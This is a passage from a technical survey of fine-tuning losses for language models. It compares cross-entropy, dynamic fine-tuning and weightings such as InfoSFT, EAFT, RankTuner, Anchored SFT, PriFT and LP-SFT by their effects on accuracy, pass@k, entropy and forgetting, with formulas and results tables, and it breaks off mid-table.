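The continuum implies that DFT should work better than cross-entropy on mathematics if the base model is good at it. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (October 2026) found that the style of the solutions can reverse this result. It compared the two losses on three sets of mathematics solutions, averaging 426, 1,337 and 9,062 tokens per solution. The longest solutions came from Qwen3-4B in its "thinking" mode and include tentative ideas, expressions of doubt and restarts. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, with cross-entropy first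 and DFT second.

| Model | Short solutions | Medium solutions | Long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.8 / 37.4 | 42.8 / 44.1 | 45.6 / 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 29.3 / 43.0 | 47.5 / 48.4 | 56.1 / 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 / 33.9 | 39.2 / 39.6 | 46.4 / 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.3 / 21.8 | 29.2 / 29.6 | 30.3 / 23.3 |

DFT led by 8 to 15 points on short solutions and by about one point or less on medium ones. Cross-entropy led by 5 to 29 points on long ones. Every model got its best score from long solutions and cross-entropy, although the temperature was 1.0, which should favour DFT.

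The paper's explanation is that unlikely tokens are mostly arbitrary choices of wording in short solutions, but in long ones they often mark a change of direction, such as "wait" or "alternatively". DFT barely trains the model to produce these tokens. The lengths of the models' answers partly support this explanation. After training on long solutions with DFT, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 29,000 tokens per answer on average, about twice as many as with cross-entropy, which suggests that it had not learned when to stop. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote answers half as long with DFT as with cross-entropy, so it seems to have learned less of the long style.

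The comparison between short and long solutions doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the short ones came from a different source and the models trained on them for one epoch instead of three. The training settings were also the same for both losses, although each loss might work best with different settings.

Sabbaghi and colleagues saw the same reversal when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 70,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. On AMC problems, its accuracy with greedy decoding rose from 43.7% to 52.4% after two epochs of cross-entropy, but fell to 38.1% with DFT. When they instead trained the model for one epoch with cross-entropy and then one with DFT, accuracy rose to 49.2% and then fell to 33.6%. This result doesn't fit the continuum well, because the first epoch should have made the training tokens more likely and so moved the task towards the end where DFT works better.

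Wu and colleagues had reported the opposite for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which scored nine points higher when trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 with DFT than with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy therefore isn't always better for long reasoning, but a developer can't assume that DFT will work better just because the subject is mathematics.

### Whether GEM is prior-leaning

*Beyond Log Likelihood* also sorts earlier losses into its two groups. It classes GEM as strongly prior-leaning, which doesn't agree with GEM's gradient.

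Li and colleagues base that label on GEM's ideal solution, which is flatter than the data but keeps the same most common answers. They say their analysis of how hard a loss pushes each token doesn't cover GEM, because GEM combines several terms. But Klypa and Cherednichenko showed that GEM's push on the demonstrated token is 1 − q(y), where q is the model's distribution sharpened to temperature β. With β = 0.7 and a vocabulary of two tokens, the push is 0.985 at p = 0.05, 0.50 at p = 0.5 and 0.015 at p = 0.95. GEM therefore pushes the unlikely token 67 times as hard as the likely one. Cross-entropy pushes it 19 times as hard, and DFT pushes both equally.

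By the paper's definition, then, GEM is usually more prior-averse than cross-entropy. An exception is a token that has a low probability but is still the model's first choice, because sharpening raises its probability. At the weak end, where the theory assumes all tokens are equally likely, sharpening changes nothing, so GEM gives the same update as cross-entropy. DFT would divide that update by the vocabulary size.

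The label "prior-leaning" mixes up two ways of using what a model learned in pretraining. DFT reinforces the tokens the model already favours, while GEM leaves more probability for their alternatives. There is no reason in the gradients to expect GEM to share DFT's strengths and weaknesses, so the label could mislead a developer who uses it to predict results.

### Accuracy without diversity

The continuum predicts only accuracy. Li and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each mathematics problem but reported the average accuracy, which doesn't show whether the answers differed. Their theory can't address diversity either, because it allows only one true token in each context, so if "begin" is the true token, "start" counts as an error.

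*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* reports both average accuracy and pass@16 for models trained on the medium-length solutions.

| Model | Accuracy: cross-entropy | Accuracy: DFT | pass@16: cross-entropy | pass@16: DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 26.5 | 30.7 | 57.5 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.8 | 44.1 | 69.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2 | 39.6 | 68.1 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29.2 | 29.6 | 60.7 | 61.7 |

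DFT had the higher average accuracy on all four models but the lower pass@16 on three, by about seven points on two of them. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 19.1% accuracy per attempt and solved 62.8% of the problems within 16 attempts. DFT more than doubled its accuracy per attempt but did not increase the share of problems it solved within 16 attempts. Choosing DFT because the base model was strong would therefore have improved single answers but worsened the results of repeated sampling.

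Entropy after training seems to depend on whether the loss gives more weight to likely or unlikely tokens. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) measured the token entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME problems after training with several losses. Entropy rose slightly with cross-entropy and most with a method that gives extra weight to unlikely tokens. Among the methods that favour likely tokens, DFT reduced it the most. These measurements cover one strong model in mathematics, so they don't show whether DFT has the same effect when the base model knows little about the task.

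## What dynamic fine-tuning does to diversity, and weightings meant to correct it

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, DFT raised average accuracy but lowered pass@16 on three of four models. Other measurements also suggest that DFT often makes a model's answers more alike than cross-entropy does. Researchers have since proposed weightings meant to keep DFT's accuracy without this loss of diversity.

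### Why likely tokens become likelier

As the formula for its average push showed, DFT makes common tokens more likely and rarer ones less likely even when the model already matches the data. This happens because DFT weakens examples of rarer tokens the most. If the model gives "begin" a probability of 0.9 and "start" 0.1, a "begin" example keeps 90% of its cross-entropy push and a "start" example keeps only 10%. As "begin" becomes more likely, the push from each "start" example shrinks further.

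Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, calculated where this feedback leads. They consider an idealised training run that finds the best distribution for the current weights, recomputes the weights and repeats. After k rounds, the probability of token v is proportional to

p₀(v) × d(v)^k

where p₀ is the initial model's probability and d is the token's frequency in the data. If the model starts with "begin" and "start" equally likely and the data favour "begin" by 60 to 40, the probability of "begin" is 0.60 after one round, 0.88 after five and 0.98 after ten. Eventually only the most common token remains. Real training takes small steps instead of solving each round exactly, so the calculation gives the direction of the change but not its speed.

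Xie and colleagues describe the same feedback in terms of the target probability that DFT's gradient implies. If the model gives the demonstrated token probability p, DFT's target for it is 2p − p², whereas cross-entropy's is always 1. A token at 0.01 therefore gets a DFT target of about 0.02, one at 0.5 gets 0.75, and one at 0.9 gets 0.99.

### Entropy and repeated sampling

When Hu and colleagues tracked models during training, DFT quickly lowered token entropy and raised the probability of the top token, while cross-entropy kept the distribution flatter. The DFT model also moved furthest from the base model in KL divergence, even though DFT learns little from unlikely tokens.

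Sabbaghi and colleagues found that the model's entropy fell to zero during training with DFT but stayed high with cross-entropy. *PriFT* also found many tokens near zero entropy after DFT. Cross-entropy can make a model overconfident too. In a case study in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026), cross-entropy, importance-weighted SFT and DFT all raised the probabilities of most tokens in a worked solution, but one solution isn't enough to tell which loss narrows a model's answers most.

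DFT's effect on pass@k is less uniform. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* compares the two losses on five models and five mathematics tests, with 16 answers per problem at temperature 1.0. Averaged over the tests, DFT's pass@1 was higher than cross-entropy's on every model, but its pass@16 was lower on three models and higher on two. On Qwen3-4B, DFT solved 52.9% of problems within 16 attempts and cross-entropy solved 57.2%, while on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B DFT solved 53.2% and cross-entropy 46.7%. These averages are noisy because one test has only 30 problems and another only 40. On Minerva Math, which has 272 problems, DFT's pass@16 was lower on all five models.

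DFT's early gains may also fade when a model's own answers become its next training data. In *Success Can Still Fail*, Ng and Dodgson (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to delete disposable files without damaging a system. In each round, they trained a fresh set of added weights on successful attempts from up to three recent rounds and some fixed examples. DFT's success rate rose quickly and then fell sharply, averaging 22.2% at round six. Cross-entropy did worse, at 3.2%, and all its runs stopped by round eight because they produced too few successes to continue. These figures measure success, not variety, so they don't show that narrowing caused DFT's decline.

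### How much of DFT's advantage comes from sampling

Sabbaghi and colleagues conclude that DFT has higher pass@1 because it is less sensitive to sampling noise, the stray tokens that can ruin a long solution. They add that cross-entropy does better with greedy decoding and at pass@k for larger k.

The table adds their pass@8 results, sampled at temperature 0.7, to the greedy MATH-500 scores given earlier. The last two columns cover 83 AMC competition problems. InfoSFT is their own weighting.

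| Model | Training | MATH-500, greedy | MATH-500, pass@8 | AMC, greedy | AMC, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | None | 33.2 | 77.5 | 34.9 | 63.4 |
| | Cross-entropy | 61.6 | 81.1 | 31.3 | 54.4 |
| | DFT | 59.2 | 77.0 | 30.1 | 56.4 |
| | InfoSFT | 66.2 | 84.3 | 41.0 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 52.8 | 82.9 | 39.8 | 68.0 |
| | Cross-entropy | 53.4 | 84.4 | 39.9 | 62.1 |
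| | DFT | 65.4 | 83.2 | 34.1 | 58.9 |
| | InfoSFT | 69.7 | 87.2 | 43.4 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 3.2 | 20.5 | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| | Cross-entropy | 24.0 | 57.4 | 8.4 | 31.7 |
| | DFT | 15.5 | 29.6 | 6.0 | 15.2 |
| | InfoSFT | 27.8 | 58.8 | 13.2 | 35.2 |

The results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model contradict their general statement about greedy decoding. DFT beats cross-entropy by 12 points on MATH-500 with that model, and sampling noise can't explain a lead at temperature 0. DFT also scored higher than cross-entropy on HumanEval with all three models, by between 0.9 and 3.7 points. The pass@8 results fit the claim better, with cross-entropy ahead in five of the six mathematics comparisons. The gap is largest on Llama, where DFT solved barely half as many problems as cross-entropy in eight attempts.

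Different learning rates complicate the comparison with the original DFT experiments. Wu and colleagues used 0.00005 for both Qwen models and 0.00002 for Llama-3.1-8B. Sabbaghi and colleagues also used 0.00005 for the smaller Qwen model, but 0.00001 for the larger one and for Llama. At that lower rate, training with cross-entropy barely changed the larger Qwen model's greedy score and left it below the smaller model's, so the larger model may have been undertrained. When Wu and colleagues tested both rates on the smaller model, 0.00001 gave worse results than 0.00005 with both cross-entropy and DFT.

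The smaller Qwen model therefore offers the closest comparison, since both groups trained it on 100,000 examples from the same dataset at the same learning rate. On MATH-500, DFT led by 21 points when Wu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0, but trailed slightly when the other group used greedy decoding. The decoding method probably explains much of this change, but not all of it. DFT's own score was almost six points lower with greedy decoding, which should have raised it by reducing noise, so the two groups' training or test procedures must have differed in other ways.

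### InfoSFT: the most weight in the middle

InfoSFT gives the most weight to tokens to which the model assigns moderate probability. Sabbaghi and colleagues derive the weight by working out how far one example should move the model if the goal is to match an expert's whole distribution, not just to reproduce that example.

Let p be the model's probability for the demonstrated token and r the probability an expert would give it. The derivation uses log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). It considers an update that rewards the demonstrated token and penalizes KL divergence from the current model. The best such update multiplies the token's probability by some factor exp(u) and rescales the distribution, which adds u to the token's log-odds. The forward KL divergence from the expert to the updated model is lowest when the token's new probability is exactly r, so

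u = logit(r) − logit(p)

If the model already gives the token more probability than the expert would, u is negative and the token should become less likely.

To turn this reward into a weight for supervised training, Sabbaghi and colleagues multiply it by p, the same step that turns DFT's constant reward into a weight of p. They don't know r for each token, so they replace it with a constant, 0.93. They also set negative weights to zero, because otherwise training would make routine words such as "is" and "of" less likely. The result is

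w(p) = p × max(0, logit(0.93) − logit(p))

InfoSFT's weight peaks near p = 0.57 and is zero above p = 0.93. It is about 0.07 at p = 0.01, 1.29 at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 0.95, compared with 0.01, 0.5 and 0.95 for DFT.

The formula also explains why InfoSFT doesn't concentrate on one token as DFT does. If 60% of the examples in a large dataset use "begin" and 40% use "start", the pushes balance when the model gives "begin" a probability of 0.63, close to its share of the data. Sabbaghi and colleagues show that, apart from the cut-off at 0.93, InfoSFT is equivalent to DFT with an entropy term. This term rewards uncertainty between the demonstrated token and all the others, although the published formula gives it the wrong sign.

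The weakest part of the derivation is the constant. Sabbaghi and colleagues estimate it from the average probability that several models gave to tokens in their own correct answers, which ranged from 90.5% to 93.6%. This measures the models' confidence, not an expert's. They also compared pass@1 at several values before choosing 0.93. Their proof that InfoSFT brings a model closer to the expert than DFT or cross-entropy holds only if the model gives every demonstration a probability below about 0.13. But they apply the method to individual tokens, and *Beyond Log Likelihood* found average token probabilities of about 0.8 in worked mathematics solutions. The proof therefore doesn't cover most of the tokens in the main experiments.

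InfoSFT had the best score in every mathematics column of the table for all three models. It beat cross-entropy on MATH-500 by 3.8 to 16.3 points with greedy decoding and by 1.4 to 3.2 points at pass@8. It also kept entropy from collapsing. On programming tasks, it scored about the same as DFT on the Qwen models and three points higher on HumanEval with Llama.

### An unfamiliar reasoning format

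InfoSFT still gives very little weight to tokens the model almost never produces (about 0.001 at p = 0.0001). This matters when the examples use a new format, such as a special marker that opens a long passage of reasoning. In the experiment with 70,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, described earlier for DFT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn the marker when trained with InfoSFT, and its answers stayed short.

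| Training | AMC, one attempt | AMC, pass@8 | AIME, one attempt | AIME, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 70.5 | 16.3 | 33.3 |
| Cross-entropy, two epochs | 52.4 | 80.7 | 20.0 | 43.3 |
| DFT, two epochs | 38.1 | 62.7 | 8.8 | 16.7 |
| InfoSFT, two epochs | 47.5 | 73.5 | 13.8 | 26.7 |
| Cross-entropy, then DFT | 33.6 | 59.0 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Cross-entropy, then InfoSFT | 50.9 | 76.4 | 20.8 | 50.0 |

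The model learned more from plain cross-entropy than from InfoSFT on both tests. One epoch of cross-entropy followed by one of InfoSFT gave the best AIME results, which fits the idea that cross-entropy can introduce a format and InfoSFT can refine it. But the 6.7-point lead at pass@8 on AIME is only two problems, and on AMC, two epochs of cross-entropy did better than the combination.

Sabbaghi and colleagues found a similar limit when they measured forgetting. They trained the same model on chemistry questions and on tool use, with several learning rates and one or two epochs. On chemistry, InfoSFT gave the highest accuracy and preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. On tool use, where the examples follow a specialised format, cross-entropy gave better results on the new task but caused more forgetting.

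### Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning

InfoSFT and DFT weight each demonstrated token based only on its probability. A token with a probability of 0.05 therefore gets the same weight whether the model puts most of the remaining probability on one other token or spreads it across twenty. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, argue that these cases need different treatment. They attribute much of the forgetting in SFT to "confident conflicts", where the model gives one token a high probability but the example demonstrates another. In one of their illustrations, the model predicts "ball" where the example says "truncated icosahedron".

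To test this, they dropped tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy from the loss. Forgetting almost disappeared. Their method, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT), replaces this cutoff with a gradual weight:

w = H₂₀ / 3

Here H₂₀ is the entropy of the 20 most probable tokens. Its maximum is ln 20, or about 3, so the weight runs from 0 for a certain prediction to about 1 for an even split among the 20. If the model gives "coffee" a probability of 0.98 and "tea" 0.02, the entropy is 0.10 and the weight is 0.03, whichever drink the example contains. EAFT therefore makes small updates wherever the model is confident, whether or not its prediction matches the example.

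Because the weight does not depend on the demonstrated token, every example in a given context has the same weight. If the software also treats the weight as a constant, as DFT does, the pushes balance at the same point as with cross-entropy, when the model's probabilities match the data. This is useful for diversity, but a model that starts out nearly certain will learn alternatives very slowly.

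Diao and colleagues trained three models on 19,000 correct mathematics answers written by a larger model. The table gives the average score on three mathematics tests, then the average on three general tests.

| Model | Before training | Cross-entropy | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.3 / 81.1 | 69.4 / 76.5 | 63.5 / 78.1 | 69.3 / 80.1 |
| GLM4-9B | 34.5 / 76.6 | 40.1 / 70.6 | 36.4 / 68.2 | 39.4 / 72.7 |
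| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.8 / 84.8 | 66.5 / 81.6 | 55.3 / 80.7 | 65.5 / 83.7 |

EAFT scored within a point of cross-entropy in mathematics and caused less forgetting on all three models. DFT caused more forgetting than cross-entropy on two of them and improved mathematics less on all three. The size of EAFT's benefit depends partly on the choice of general tests. For Qwen3-4B, most of it came from CLUEWSC, a Chinese language test, where scores fell 10.7 points with cross-entropy and 1.5 with EAFT. On MMLU, which covers many subjects, the two methods differed by 0.1 points. In medicine, EAFT matched cross-entropy on the new task and again caused less forgetting. In tool use, it scored 0.6 points lower than cross-entropy on the task and 2.7 higher on the general tests.

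Diao and colleagues attribute the damage from confident conflicts to very large gradients. But when the demonstrated token has probability 0.05, the gradient with respect to the logits is only about 1.4 times as long if one other token has all the remaining probability as it is if 19 others share it equally. The harm may come more from what the update overwrites than from its size.

The model also needs to learn from some confident conflicts. When Diao and colleagues dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the average mathematics score was 65.6, compared with 69.3 for EAFT. They advise against using EAFT to correct outdated facts and warn that it can preserve a model's confident mistakes.

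### RankTuner

*Probability-Entropy Calibration* proposes RankTuner, which also combines probability and entropy but treats confident conflicts in nearly the opposite way. It prioritizes correcting the model when most of the probability is on a wrong token. When the probability is spread over many tokens, RankTuner treats the demonstrated one as probably interchangeable with others, as "essentially" is with "basically".

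To separate the two cases, RankTuner compares two ranks. The first is the demonstrated token's place, R, when the vocabulary is sorted from most to least probable. The second is the average rank of a token drawn from the model's distribution. A token that ranks tenth is a bad miss if the average is 1.1, but unremarkable if the average is 10. The training weight replaces these ranks with approximations based on probability and entropy:

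S = (p × s)^(−K), where K = 1 / [log₂(max(R, s) + 1)]²

The term s is a lower limit on the average rank. If the entropy H, in bits, is at least 2, s is 2^H/4 + 1. Otherwise, s is 2 minus the probability of the top token. RankTuner multiplies S by DFT's weight, p, for mathematics and uses S alone for general tasks.

The table compares the weights in three situations, using the mathematics version of RankTuner. In the third situation, the demonstrated token is the tenth most likely of twenty tokens with almost equal probabilities. The last row gives the probability at which the pushes balance for a token that appears in 60% of the data and whose only alternative appears in the other 40%.

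| Situation | Cross-entropy | DFT | InfoSFT | EAFT | RankTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated token at 0.95, one rival at 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| Demonstrated token at 0.05, one rival at 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Demonstrated token at 0.05, nineteen similar rivals | 1 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Balance point for a 60% token | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

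RankTuner gives the confident conflict about three times the weight of the undecided case, while EAFT gives it about one-fifteenth the weight. RankTuner behaves like DFT on confident, correct tokens, but it sharpens the distribution less than DFT overall because updates on unlikely tokens, which counteract the sharpening, keep more of their weight.

These methods don't always use entropy to preserve diversity. In *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use another measure of spread, −ln Σp², to set how much training relies on the model's prediction. One of the faults they find in cross-entropy is that it sharpens confident predictions too weakly.

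*Probability-Entropy Calibration* tests several of the weightings on 10,000 mathematics examples. The table shows pass@1 and then pass@16, averaged over the five tests.

| Model | Before training | Cross-entropy | DFT | EAFT | RankTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 12.6 / 53.6 | 17.5 / 46.7 | 30.0 / 53.2 | 17.2 / 47.8 | 30.3 / 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 15.1 / 57.3 | 23.4 / 57.2 | 34.6 / 53.8 | 24.0 / 55.7 | 37.3 / 63.3 |
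| Qwen3-4B | 36.7 / 58.1 | 22.7 / 57.2 | 34.4 / 52.9 | 22.5 / 57.9 | 36.8 / 64.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1 / 57.7 | 25.1 / 56.0 | 38.6 / 56.7 | 26.2 / 59.9 | 40.7 / 66.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 / 11.2 | 6.2 / 32.9 | 10.7 / 30.9 | 6.1 / 31.0 | 11.9 / 39.0 |

RankTuner matched or exceeded DFT's pass@1 and had the highest pass@16 on every model. EAFT gave results close to cross-entropy's. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, EAFT again resembled cross-entropy, raising entropy slightly, while RankTuner reduced entropy but stayed closest to the original model's level.

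The rank comparison may not be responsible for all of RankTuner's improvement over DFT. The same tests include Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR), which raises p to a power set by the average loss in each batch and keeps every weight at or above 0.01. TALR ignores entropy and rank, yet its pass@16 was 3.5 to 6.7 points higher than DFT's across all five models. RankTuner's pass@16 was 0.5 to 4.7 points higher than TALR's. All the models sampled at temperature 1.0, which again puts cross-entropy at a disadvantage on pass@1. On Qwen3-4B, cross-entropy lowered pass@1 by 14 points but pass@16 by only one, so the model could still find most of the solutions but produced them less reliably.

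## Losses that hold the model near its pretrained distribution

DFT, InfoSFT, EAFT and RankTuner only weight the cross-entropy update, so they can't protect a plausible alternative like "tea" without also protecting gibberish. Another group of losses uses the base model's estimate of which alternatives are plausible. These losses keep a frozen copy of the base model, called the reference model, so that the estimate stays the same while the trained model changes.

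### Choosing a target for every token

Xie and colleagues describe fine-tuning losses by the next-token distribution that each one trains the model to match. In their framework, the target gives the demonstrated token y a share g of the probability and divides the remaining 1 − g according to another distribution, r. The loss then has two parts:

L = −g ln p(y) − (1 − g) Σ_k r(k) ln p(k)

The first part of the loss trains the model to imitate the example as usual, and the second trains it to match the distribution r. If r is the base model's distribution, the second part equals, up to a constant, a forward KL penalty for moving away from it. One training step changes each token's logit by the learning rate times the difference between the token's target probability and its current probability.

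In the earlier four-token example, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third token is the demonstrated one. Suppose g is 0.7 and the other 0.3 goes to the alternatives in proportion to their original probabilities. The target is then 0.15, 0.1125, 0.7 and 0.0375, which keeps the alternatives' ratio of 4 to 3 to 1.

The first step towards this fixed target changes the logits by −0.25, −0.1875, +0.5 and −0.0625. These are the cross-entropy changes multiplied by 0.625, so at first the target only makes the update smaller. After ten steps, cross-entropy has raised the demonstrated token's probability to 0.92 and flattened the alternatives' ratio to about 1.8 to 1.7 to 1. Training towards the fixed target stops with the demonstrated token at 0.7 and the alternatives back at their original ratio of 4 to 3 to 1.

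Token weights also fit the framework. A weight w between 0 and 1 is equivalent to setting g = w and r to the model's current distribution. Matching a model to itself produces no gradient, so the second part has no effect, and the target changes whenever the model does. GEM fits less well because its gradient in the four-token example implies a target of −0.06 for the most likely alternative, which isn't a probability. Xie and colleagues therefore extend the framework with a negative component for GEM.

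### Label smoothing

Label smoothing uses a uniform distribution for r. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) gives an equivalent form, which adds a penalty to cross-entropy:

L = −ln p(y) + (ε / (1 − ε)) KL(uniform ‖ p)

Here ε is the share of probability that smoothing spreads evenly over the vocabulary. With ε = 0.3, the target in the four-token example is 0.075, 0.075, 0.775 and 0.075, so the three other tokens become equally likely and lose their ratio of 4 to 3 to 1.

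Researchers have studied label smoothing in fine-tuning mainly as a way to improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction tuning made models overconfident in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) reports that smoothing helps models stay calibrated during SFT. It did little for models with a large vocabulary and a small hidden size (the length of the internal vector from which a model computes its logits), because these models have difficulty becoming overconfident. Better calibration doesn't necessarily mean more varied answers, since a smoothed model may shift probability to nonsense.

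### Anchored SFT

Zhu and colleagues, who found that DFT did badly on small medical datasets, attribute the problem to drift. The model moves further and further from its starting point because nothing in DFT's loss pulls it back. Their remedy, Anchored SFT, adds a KL penalty to DFT's loss:

L = L_DFT + λ KL(base ‖ p)

They set λ to 0.05. In the target framework, g is then p/(p + λ), where p is the probability the model currently gives the demonstrated token. So g is 0.95 when p is 0.9 but only 0.17 when p is 0.01, which means the base model has the most influence when p is low.

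Even this small penalty can stop DFT from eliminating the less common choice. In the earlier case of 60% "begin" and 40% "start", DFT alone eventually drops "start". If the base model gives the two words equal probability, Anchored SFT with λ = 0.05 settles at 89% "begin" and 11% "start", which still exaggerates the majority.

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on medical questions and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. The table gives average accuracy for two dataset sizes and includes a model trained with ordinary cross-entropy plus a KL penalty.

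| Training | Medicine, 10,000 | Medicine, 100,000 | Mathematics, 10,000 | Mathematics, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.38 | 31.38 | 12.61 | 12.61 |
| Cross-entropy | 33.37 | 35.71 | 16.73 | 19.15 |
| Cross-entropy + KL | 30.95 | 31.85 | 16.79 | 19.22 |
| DFT | 29.19 | 38.06 | 27.77 | 26.04 |
| Anchored SFT | 42.03 | 39.98 | 28.75 | 30.50 |

Anchored SFT did best in all four columns, and its lead was largest in medicine with little data. In mathematics, DFT's weighting accounted for most of the improvement over cross-entropy. With 30,000 examples, Anchored SFT scored slightly below DFT, at 27.18 against 27.66.

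The penalty requires the reference model's full distribution at every position. Keeping that model loaded raised memory use from 39 to 88 GB for LLaMA-2-7B, and training took 24% longer. A version that uses less memory trains only small added matrices. Switching them off recovers the base model, so no second copy is needed. This version used 41 GB and took 13% longer than ordinary SFT, but its medical score was 39.45 instead of 42.03.

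### Taking the weights from the frozen model

Like DFT, *PriFT* weights tokens by probability, but it computes the weights from the base model. In the simpler version, PriFT-prob, the weight is the base model's probability for the demonstrated token, p₀(y). DFT starts with the same weight but updates it as the model changes.

Fixing the weights breaks DFT's feedback loop. With enough data, PriFT-prob's loss is lowest when each token's probability is proportional to p₀ times its frequency in the data. This is the first round of the calculation by Hu and colleagues, which DFT repeats indefinitely. The base model's preferences still affect the result. If the base model gives "begin" a probability of 0.9 and the data favor "begin" 60 to 40, the trained model gives it 0.93.

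The second version, PriFT-mass, either applies the ordinary cross-entropy update to a token or drops it. It adds up the base model's probabilities for the demonstrated token and every token that is no more likely, and keeps the demonstrated token only if the total is at least 0.5. This rule keeps the base model's most likely token even when its probability is low, but it can drop other plausible tokens. In the four-token example, the total is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so training ignores the demonstrated token. Likewise, if the base model gives "begin" 0.51 and "start" 0.49, PriFT-mass trains only on the examples that use "begin".

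*PriFT* compares these losses on five mathematics tests, after one training pass through 100,000 worked solutions. The table shows average accuracy per attempt and then pass@16, both at temperature 1.0.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.95 / 64.12 | 29.87 / 66.40 |
| Cross-entropy | 23.54 / 55.52 | 23.22 / 55.03 |
| DFT | 35.89 / 53.86 | 36.36 / 57.41 |
| Anchored SFT | 35.90 / 60.85 | 35.01 / 62.33 |
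| PriFT-prob | 39.65 / 68.62 | 36.65 / 63.77 |
| PriFT-mass | 40.67 / 69.60 | 39.21 / 65.58 |

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding the anchor to DFT left accuracy per attempt unchanged and raised pass@16 by seven points. Freezing the weights raised pass@16 by almost 15 points. Over three training runs, pass@16 averaged 55.0% for DFT and 68.5% for PriFT-prob, with standard deviations of about one point. On Qwen3-8B-Base, even PriFT-mass solved slightly fewer problems in 16 attempts than the model before fine-tuning.

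The gap between DFT and PriFT depends on the number of attempts. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with k ranging from 1 to 64 attempts, DFT did well at small k, but its pass@k levelled off sooner than the other methods'. Both versions of PriFT stayed strong over the whole range. PriFT also left a wider spread of token entropies than DFT. All the methods used the same sampling temperature, and a higher one might have helped DFT at large k.

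Two further tests suggest that the source of the weights is responsible. Three other weightings, including EAFT and TALR, also gained 0.8 to 5.6 points in pass@16 when they used the base model's predictions. Freezing alone isn't enough, because when the weights came from a frozen copy that DFT had already trained on 2,000 medical questions, the new model did much worse than when they came from the original base model.

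PriFT doesn't always add much variety. With solutions written by a related Qwen model, cross-entropy reached 68.4% at pass@16 and PriFT-prob reached 70.0%. PriFT also doesn't keep the model closer to its starting point than cross-entropy does. In the medical experiment, its KL divergence from the base model was far below DFT's but close to cross-entropy's.

Computing the weights takes one extra pass through the training data. This adds a third to the computation when training for one epoch, or a sixth when training for two. The software stores only one number per token, so the reference model doesn't have to stay in memory.

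### Preserving only the odds among alternatives

An ordinary KL penalty also applies to the demonstrated token, so it limits how much training can raise that token's probability. In the four-token example, adding the penalty to cross-entropy with weight 1 stops the probability from rising above 0.6. Wang and colleagues designed LP-SFT to avoid this conflict.

LP-SFT takes the base model's ten most probable tokens at each position and removes the demonstrated one if it is among them. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, for both the base model and the model in training, and penalizes the KL divergence between the two:

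L = −ln p(y) + μ KL(base alternatives ‖ current alternatives)

The main experiments use μ = 1. In the four-token example, the base model's probabilities for the three alternatives, rescaled to sum to 1, are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. After one cross-entropy step, they would be 0.46, 0.38 and 0.16. The penalty then pushes the alternatives' logits by +0.04, −0.01 and −0.03 and has no direct effect on the demonstrated token.

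Both design choices are needed to keep the penalty from counteracting cross-entropy, which raises the demonstrated token's probability. If the demonstrated token stays in the set, the penalty pulls its probability back towards the pretrained value. Without rescaling, the penalty raises the total probability of the alternatives, which lowers that of the demonstrated token.

The penalty protects the alternatives' proportions but not their total probability. If the data contain only one answer, the loss is still lowest when the demonstrated token has probability 1. If the alternatives have shrunk to a total of 0.08 but kept their original ratio, the most likely one has 0.04, compared with about 0.03 after ten steps of plain cross-entropy. This difference at the trained position is small, so any large benefit probably comes from how the penalty changes the shared weights, and therefore the predictions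 in other contexts.

Wang and colleagues measured that effect on text outside the fine-tuning data. They had each base model solve 300 mathematics problems and identified every alternative to which it gave at least 5% probability. They counted an alternative as eliminated if its probability fell below 0.1% after fine-tuning on UltraFeedback's general instructions. LP-SFT eliminated the fewest, 0.8% to 1.8%, but cross-entropy also eliminated only 3.7% to 13.3%. DFT eliminated about 70%.

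The next table shows Qwen3-14B's scores after the same training. Each cell lists pass@1 first, then pass@16 for mathematics or pass@10 for programming.

| Training | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 / 89.4 | 77.7 / 93.3 |
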